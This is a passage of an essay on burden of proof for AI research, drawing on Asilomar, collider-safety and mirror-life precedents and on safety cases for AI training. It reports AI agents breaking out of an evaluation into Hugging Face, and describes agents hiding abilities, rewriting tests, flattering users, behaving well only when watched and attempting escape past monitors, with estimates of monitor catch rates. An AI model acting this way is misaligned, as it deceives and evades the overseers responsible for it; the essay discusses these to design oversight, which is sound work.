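In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* required the barriers to match the estimated risk of each experiment, with standards that would start strict and change as people learned more.

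A researcher who joined DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature had to do little more than wear a lab coat and avoid eating at the bench. An experiment that might create a severe disease required airlocks, exit showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Anyone who put animal-virus DNA into bacteria had to use a strain that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. The participants put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

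So the burden fell on the researcher to show that she could contain her new organism, not that it was harmless, which nobody could have proved. Other people could check containment by releasing a weakened strain into a test environment and seeing whether it survived. The participants insisted that researchers test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. They acknowledged that estimating the risks, the other half of the scheme, would be difficult and intuitive at first.

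The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist on the committee that had drafted them, thought they were "excessively cautious" because nobody had shown that any of the experiments carried a high risk, Takeshita reported in *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*. LeCun makes much the same complaint about AI. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist on the other side of the debate, warned against letting NIH regulate research that it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

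Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, came to think that a more practical mistake caused most of the damage. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but that NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. The biologists who drafted them had also consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain, E. coli K-12, could become an epidemic germ. The guidelines then hardly changed for two and a half years. In the meantime, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills. Opponents sued to stop all recombinant DNA research and, in a separate case, to block a study that NIH wanted to carry out to assess the risk. Blocking the study would have left everyone arguing without that evidence for longer, but the court refused to do so.

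Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced the barriers for others. The Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, covered the relaxation under the title *Shifting the Burden of Proof* (1978). A year after the revision took effect, NIH relaxed the rules again for some work with K-12, the strain researchers used in about 80 per cent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By about 1982 little central oversight remained.

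LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that all this delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the delay was arguably reasonable given what people knew in 1975, though he is judging a process he took part in. Fredrickson is more critical in the preface, where he writes that Asilomar's restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" because they severely limited the experiments. Byrnes's proposed halt faces the same objection.

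### Particle colliders

Physical barriers can contain bacteria, but they would not help if a physics experiment destroyed the planet. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing strangelets, clumps of a new form of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he called an actual disaster "not plausible", but that newspapers took up the story anyway. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reproduces the Sunday Times headline, "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

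Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would contain a third. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, lists the conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, and so would negatively charged clumps of it. The collider would have to produce such a clump, which would then have to survive as it slowed down in the surrounding material. The clump would also have to fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

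Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to collect the safety arguments in one document, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Wilczek was on the committee, so he helped judge a hazard he had publicised himself. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also relied on its own group of physicists to review the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger machine. Both laboratories accepted that they had to answer the safety concerns, but they also chose who would judge their answers.

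Both reviews relied heavily on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could start a runaway reaction, one should have destroyed the Moon long ago. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded from the survival of the Sun, white dwarfs, neutron stars and other bodies that the LHC's collisions could not be dangerous.

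Cosmic rays hitting the Moon don't exactly match the collisions in RHIC, however. Whatever a cosmic ray produces there flies on at high speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave something nearly at rest. One group of physicists therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, which would then explode. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year.

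Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that these bounds could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties, although this left the theoretical arguments intact. He also noted that the Brookhaven committee's revised report no longer tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. That matters because physicists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Kent quoted one claim that RHIC would be "safe to run" for 500 million years. If the risk were one in 500 million per year, the chance of a disaster over those 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

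### When the safety argument may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raise a more general problem. When experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they have calculated the chance *if their argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The chance that people actually need to know is

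P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the chance of X given A. An expert report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose that a report puts this chance at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the reader still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

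P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001)

which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. A more impressive calculation would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, a member of CERN's review group, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. With that figure in the formula, the answer is still about one in a million.

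Estimating a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Other researchers have estimated from data on retractions that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes in well-understood fields, even when they know lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

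The RHIC estimate had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, far above the risk that the physicists had calculated. The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people would find themselves on an intact planet even if collisions destroyed most planets. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The mistake therefore made no practical difference, but nobody knew that when the machine started.

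Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept an average of 1,000 deaths in return for running the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone must be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no good reason to be that confident, since hardly anyone has much idea what to expect if the physics is wrong. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

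An obvious objection is that the formula could forbid anything, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. The paper's reply is that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. A collider, by contrast, had a mechanism that physicists thought worth investigating. The paper also acknowledges that its own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in ten million.

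The formula also implies that a proponent can strengthen a safety case by adding independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. CERN's physicists had a similar set of arguments about black holes. They first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. One that didn't evaporate could be dangerous here but harmless when created by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, and known physics made it unlikely that a black hole would do that without also evaporating. Finally, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in one argument would not undermine the others unless they shared a wrong assumption.

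Opponents of the LHC sued to stop it, but CERN switched it on. Ord and colleagues had recommended that two teams carry out future reviews, one to estimate the risk and one to argue that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other in turn.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Nearly all natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, while most of life's key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

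In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), came with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds because of their own analysis.

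The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, because they recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might have trouble attacking it for the same reason. It would find less food than an ordinary bacterium, but if robust enough it might still spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists invited others to look for mistakes in this reasoning, and said nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the fear was misplaced.

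In legal terms, the critics first met a duty to produce evidence, then placed a duty to persuade on anyone who wants to make a mirror organism. The standard is high. At a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar, researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty that opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Scientists can do some of that research without making the organism, for example by testing how immune cells react to single mirror molecules. It is less clear whether such tests could ever be convincing about a whole bacterium.

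Several American funders have since said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, told *Nature* in 2025 that almost everyone agrees that making mirror life is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) repeats his remark but finds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might expect.

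Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules, but some of the same research could lead towards a mirror cell, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which work to restrict. An agreement among scientists also binds only those who agree. A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that some scientists may reject the concerns or think they can control the risk. It recommends acting before anyone makes a mirror organism, because there may be few warning signs and containment may be impossible once one exists.

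The hazard is still uncertain. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's unusual structure could also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") on the Russian-language news site kz24.news.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Colliders | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the hazard | Biologists in the field | A physicist, then newspapers and outside critics | Biologists, several of whom had wanted to make mirror organisms |
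| Who had to answer | Researchers planning experiments | The laboratories | Anyone who wants to make a mirror organism |
| What evidence counted | Barriers that matched the estimated risk | Physical theory and the survival of the Moon and stars | Convincing research that the risk is not severe, which nobody has produced |
| Who judged | The Asilomar participants, then NIH and its committee | Physicists whom the laboratories chose | Individual funders and scientific bodies, with no single judge |
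| What followed | A pause, then strict rules that NIH soon relaxed | Both machines ran | Refusals to fund the work and calls for a moratorium |

In all three cases, proponents carried some burden even though nobody had demonstrated any harm. Critics had to say what they feared, but they did not have to make a dangerous organism first. This counts against the claim that asking AI researchers for a safety argument would be unheard of in science. It doesn't show that such a demand is wise, and three well-known cases are weak evidence about the many experiments that scientists simply carried out.

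Byrnes's warning about agents that learn from reward is most like the warning about mirror life, because he too reasons from how the parts work to what the finished thing would do. Biologists can test more of their reasoning, though, because they can already expose immune cells to mirror proteins, while nobody can isolate and examine the planning ability of a future agent. The mirror-life scientists also persuaded people who had wanted to do the work, and Byrnes has not persuaded LeCun, Silver or Sutton. A sceptic could fairly ask AI critics for something as thorough as the 299-page report on mirror life. A critic could reply that Berg and his colleagues stopped work in 1974 with far less evidence.

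The Asilomar approach to containment suits small AI experiments well. A weak agent in a closed simulation resembles a weakened bacterium, and a developer can delete a program more easily than a biologist can recover an escaped microbe. But unlike a bacterium, an AI agent can look for a way out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. Developers who rely on a sealed environment would at least have to test it first, as the Asilomar participants required for weakened bacteria.

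The Asilomar participants worried about batches over ten litres because a larger batch has more of the same bacteria and is harder to contain. But a much larger AI model may have new abilities, so a good safety record with small models is weaker evidence that scaling up is safe than a good record with small batches.

AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because there is no billion-year record of superhuman agents on other planets for astronomers to check. The nearest thing is the human brain, which shows that intelligent beings can be kind or ruthless. Mirror life has no natural experiment either, and scientists took the lack of one as a reason for more caution. A proponent of AI could answer that almost every invention has no such experiment.

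Without a natural experiment or a settled theory, an AI safety argument is also much more likely than a physicist's to contain a serious flaw. Suppose a team argues that its new training method has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula then gives

(0.001 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.0108

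or about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the team's figure. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reader should ask how the team might be wrong as well as what its argument concludes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough estimates like these, since people who manage risks often have nothing better and still have to choose. It also argues that the worry about letting tiny probabilities forbid everything hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

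The recombinant DNA pause worked partly because the community was small and depended on public money. A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose his grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980. NIH had much less power over companies, which submitted their plans voluntarily. AI developers mostly spend private money, so they are more like those companies than like publicly funded scientists. But a very large training run needs so much computing power that few organisations can afford one, and that group may be smaller than the one that met at Asilomar. Early research on a new method is spread across many more groups.

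People also disagree about what the recombinant DNA case teaches. Because the feared epidemics never came, it can look like a false alarm in which biologists lost years of work and faced lawsuits and a dozen proposed laws. Fredrickson blames overreaction for much of that trouble but thinks scientists were right to pause and should do so again when they face real uncertainty. If the delay was only two or three years, an AI researcher could see a similar pause as a small sacrifice for safety. But biologists could end their pause because they had barriers they could test and soon learned that the usual bacteria were harmless, whereas Byrnes's pause has no foreseeable end of that kind.

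Giving up mirror organisms sacrifices little because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can still make. But in the AI projects that worry Byrnes, people want the capable agent itself. He would also stop most work on the agent's other parts, which is rather like asking chemists to give up mirror proteins as well.

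## From safety cases for deployment to a safety argument for research

The Asilomar participants asked each researcher to show that her barriers suited her experiment. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants write a far more detailed argument of this kind, called a safety case, and AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. A team with a new training method can use only part of it, because the team has no finished model to write about.

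### How a safety case works

Britain's nuclear industry adopted the safety case in 1965, when energy and transport companies usually showed that a design was safe by showing that it followed specific rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about whether the whole system was safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe and the developer has to argue otherwise, which in legal terms gives the developer the burden of persuasion.

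A safety case consists of a claim, a setting, an argument and evidence. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that a chatbot has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The setting is that anyone with a free account can use the chatbot while another AI program watches for misuse and alerts staff. The argument is that the chatbot isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers. The case also leaves a margin for improvements, such as a year of better prompting. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

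A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes an argument. Somebody has to explain why passing the tests would mean that the model's risk is as low as claimed.

### Four arguments about one coding agent

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent, and the outcome it most wants to prevent is the agent copying itself to an outside computer. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument the company could make.

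The company could first argue *inability*, meaning that the agent could not escape even if nobody tried to stop it. Testers would choose tasks the agent would need to do to escape, such as finding weaknesses in a login system, and train it on human demonstrations. If the agent still fails at these tasks, it probably cannot escape. But the testers may have overlooked another way out, and a more advanced agent might pretend to be less able than it is.

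If the agent passes those tests, the company could make a *control* argument. The agent might be able to escape from an open network, but it works in an isolated one, where a second model checks its actions. Testers assume the agent is trying as hard as it can to escape, and measure how often it succeeds.

A third argument is *trustworthiness*, the claim that the agent could get past the controls but would not try. The company would have to show that the agent's good behaviour in tests will continue in real use. An agent waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave would pass the same tests, and Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out for advanced AI will probably require fundamental research advances.

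Finally, if the agent's work becomes too complicated for people to check, the company could argue *deference*, relying on AI advisers that judge the agent to be safe. It would have to show that the advisers judge safety at least as well as human experts and report their judgements honestly, so it would still need a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

A company can combine these arguments. Suppose that in simulated escape attempts the agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the monitor catches it 95 per cent of the time, and the remaining attempts fail unnoticed. If the company shuts the agent down as soon as it catches one attempt, the chance that an agent that keeps trying will escape first is

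0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.95)

or about 1 per cent. If the company also has reason to think there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the agent would ever try, the overall risk is about 0.05 per cent. That is below 0.1 per cent, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

The first figure comes from experiments but may be too low, because an agent could learn from attempts that nobody noticed. The paper suggests giving the agent practice attempts before measuring its success. The 5 per cent figure is much harder to defend, because nobody knows how to measure an agent's willingness to escape.

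### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly propose to write one when a model is ready, arguing that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence that it is safe.

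Their criticism supports the case for requiring a safety argument before scaling. Feakins and colleagues say that a through-life safety case might have managers consider the possible harms of a novel architecture before anyone develops it, such as one that performs better but reasons in a way people cannot read. If the monitor in the coding example depends on reading the agent's reasoning, researchers who chose such an architecture years earlier could remove the company's best control argument.

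Engineers also follow a fixed order in dealing with hazards: they first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce any risk they could not eliminate, and finally name someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For an AI team, eliminating a hazard may mean choosing a different reward function or training method. That change is far easier to make while the method is still an idea than after a company has built its products on it. I think this is the best practical reason to ask for a safety argument early.

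The same critics warn against writing separate safety cases for different stages, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A research team could address this concern by keeping one document and adding to it throughout the project. Whoever later writes the deployment case could then see which hazards the researchers noticed at the start and what they did about them.

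Safety cases have weaknesses even in industries where they are established. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written mainly to get a signature. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Their long use in other industries is therefore a reason to try them in AI research, but it does little to show that the results can be trusted.

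### What changes when there is no finished system

A safety case starts with a description of the system and its setting. A team with a new training method would struggle to write that description, because the same method might train both a program that plays games and an agent with access to a bank's computers.

The team also has few test results. If a small agent behaves well in 300 independent runs, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 100. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to that agent in situations like those in the test, not to a much larger version.

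The four types of argument suffer from this to different degrees.

| Argument | In a small experiment | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Strong, because a weak agent in a simulation can hardly do serious damage | When the agent approaches dangerous abilities, or nobody can predict which abilities the next run will add |
| Control | Strong, if the team has tested the barriers | When the agent can think of ways out that the testers cannot |
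| Trustworthiness | Limited, but the team can study what the training teaches the agent to pursue | When the agent can recognise a test and has a reason to behave differently in one |
| Deference | Possible only if the team has reliable advisers from some other approach | When the advisers do not understand the new method or share its faults |

The safety argument for a small experiment rests almost entirely on inability, which is the first argument to fail as the agent improves. Clymer and colleagues expect it to fail before AI can do half of the mental work in a large economy, because an AI that useful would probably have some dangerous abilities. They expect control arguments to last longer, though perhaps not once AI produces work that people cannot reliably evaluate. After that, a developer would have to rely on arguments from trustworthiness and deference, which researchers understand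 least.

So a team with an excellent safety argument for its small experiment may have none for the large one. Repeating the small experiment would not help, since more runs of a weak agent mostly confirm that it is weak.

Trustworthiness is unusual because part of the argument for it can be made before any experiment. At the idea stage, the team can offer little more than reasoning about which motives the training method is likely to produce, the kind of reasoning Byrnes used in his criticisms of LeCun, Silver and Sutton. Clymer and colleagues include arguments of this kind, which predict from the training process how a model will behave in new situations.

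### What a research-stage argument could contain

Suppose a team has a new method for training coding agents. The reward comes partly from automatic tests of the code and partly from a network that predicts user satisfaction. The team has trained a small agent and now wants to use ten times as much computing power, then a hundred times.

The team's argument could begin with the objective. The team would publish the reward function, or show it to an independent reader if publishing it would be dangerous, and describe the data used to train the satisfaction network. It would also say what motives it expects the agent to develop, since these can differ from the reward. A critic could then look for bad ways the agent could get a high reward.

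Next, the team would list the main ways the method could fail. The agent might rewrite the tests, flatter users so that they report satisfaction, or behave well only while somebody is watching. Safety engineers keep such a list in a *hazard log*, which records each hazard and who must deal with it. A useful entry would also include what the team would expect to see if the hazard were real. For an agent that behaves well only while watched, the team might have to write "possibly nothing", and readers could then see where the argument is weakest.

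Teams tend to overlook faults in their own plans, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a *risk case*, the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, for the judge to read alongside the safety case. The idea goes back to an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case had missed important dangers. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But risk cases could still be a good supplement to safety cases, even if they are a poor replacement. Designers of a new AI method also have no record of past accidents to check their plans against, so I would keep the outside critic.

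The third part would be predictions that the team writes down before each increase in scale. The team might predict that the agent will rewrite the tests in fewer than 2 per cent of runs at ten times the computing power. If the agent does so in 9 per cent, nobody has been harmed, but the team has learned that it understands its method less well than it thought.

Correct predictions should raise a reader's confidence, though only gradually. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the team understands the method. A team that does would get each prediction right 90 per cent of the time, and one that does not would still manage it half the time by luck. After three correct predictions the chance that the team understands its method is

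0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.5³)

or about 85 per cent. The calculation assumes that the predictions are risky. If any team could have guessed the results, three successes are worth almost nothing.

A worse problem is that a prediction of good behaviour would also come true if the agent were hiding its motives. The team should therefore predict things that a deceptive agent would find harder to fake, or that would show when hiding becomes possible, such as how often the agent notices that it is in a test. It could also let an auditor train several agents with planted faults and see whether the team can predict how they will behave. Clymer and colleagues call this exercise a testbed. If the team misses half of the planted faults, finding none in its own agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

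The argument would then describe containment for the next run only. A computer without an internet connection may be enough to contain a small agent, but before running a larger one, the team would have to let capable attackers test the barriers.

Finally, the team would set conditions for stopping, again in writing and before the results arrive, because a team that has spent months on a run will otherwise find it easy to explain away a bad result. It might agree to stop if the agent rewrites tests in more than 5 per cent of runs, or if the monitor misses an escape attempt staged by testers. It would also state what it must learn before resuming. The argument would expire at a hundred times the original computing power, much as a deployment case expires once the model exceeds the margin the case allowed for.

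A team could write the first two parts before training anything, while the others become more demanding as the agent grows. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, similarly starts with preliminary tests that take little effort and adds heavier measures when a model reaches higher thresholds. But METR bases its thresholds on what a model can do, and a new training method can deserve scrutiny while its models are still weak.

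In such a document, an honest team might admit that it does not know why a much more capable agent would stay honest. The team would then have met a duty to produce evidence but not a duty to persuade. I think that is enough for a contained run at ten times the scale, because the safety argument can still rest on the agent's inability to cause harm and on the controls around it. It is not enough for a run that might produce an agent able to defeat those controls.

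### Two earlier proposals

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. They borrowed ideas from hazard analysis and offered researchers a sheet of questions to answer about their own papers. The questions cover how the work would reduce such risks, whether the results rest on fragile assumptions, and how the work might also speed up the development of dangerous abilities.

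Hendrycks and Mazeika were therefore asking about research itself, years before most writing on AI safety cases. But their questions mainly suit people who already want to make AI safer and need to check that their work does so. No one assesses the answers, there is no passing mark, and a researcher who gives a worrying answer can carry on. A team planning to scale a new method could still use, almost unchanged, the question that asks authors to argue against their own work.

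Akash Wasil and several co-authors proposed something much stricter in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A company that develops high-risk AI would bear the burden of showing that its activities, including development as well as release, keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Its evidence could concern the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. A research team could begin to collect the evidence about training early.

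Safety cases then spread quickly, mostly for deployment. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Limits on development had also appeared by then. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 draft, let the company continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high", the second-highest level, or lower. That rule depended on a particular model's score and did not require an explanation of why a training method should produce safe models.

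### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI came much closer to asking for such an explanation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says AI may not be able to match aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

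The initial guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the measures. Developers should clean up their training data and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognise tests, and block the run if this reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which would make it harder to monitor. Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter.

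These measures would supply much of the containment and several of the stopping conditions in a research-stage argument. They are more practical than most earlier proposals because a team can check whether it has carried them out. But a team that has done so still has not explained why the finished agent will have good motives, which is what Byrnes asks for.

OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning runs, not to later use of the models inside or outside the company. The word "frontier" excludes small teams, even though one of them might invent and publish a dangerous method.

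The judges would be senior people inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (*OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training*), a Chinese news report, lists reviewers such as a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

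Separate vetoes make a bad argument less likely to get through. If each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good argument, together they will reject about 27 per cent of good ones. But colleagues at the same company read the same documents and feel the same pressure to finish the run, so they will often make the same mistakes, and their real chance of catching a fatal flaw is probably lower than 87.5 per cent.

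By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release. During training, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because, it says, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. This is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations.

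Outsiders now examine some of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI that month for assessments meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together, these claims form a fairly complete outline of a trustworthiness argument, with some control added. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that the assessors' access is too narrow. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

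OpenAI has since suggested extending the burden to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a plan that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary, the plan leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass, which determine how heavy the burden is.

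Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was unsure whether the September guidelines would be enough. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he wrote that they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

### Is a burden that nobody can meet a ban?

A proponent can object that the required paperwork amounts to a ban. Nobody can prove that an agent which does not exist will be safe, so a rule requiring proof before work continues would stop every team.

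Defenders of the rule usually reply, as in the debate over the precautionary principle, that it demands evidence rather than proof. Anthropic, introducing its sketches of safety cases, accepts that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible". It asks for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the chance that training or deploying the system leads to catastrophe. British safety law does not require proof either. A company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so it can stop adding precautions when the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

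That standard works less well for AI than for a chemical plant. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction looks infinitely bad in an ordinary risk assessment. They think the British standard eases this problem, but when the possible loss is that large, almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and a strict judge could keep asking for another one. The rule would need to state a level of risk at which the team may go ahead.

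OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that a demanding internal standard can apply without stopping all work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some training and evaluation of its Astra models already met new security requirements, while many other jobs waited for engineers to upgrade their environments. Monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI acknowledged significant delays, but teams knew what they had to do to resume. The requirements mostly concerned containment and monitoring, where engineers can tell whether they have succeeded.

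The objection is much stronger for the most capable agents. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful AI, and none got top marks on all three. Asking a team for evidence instead of proof does not help if neither exists. For now, the burden would amount to a ban on training runs for these agents, and its supporters should say so.

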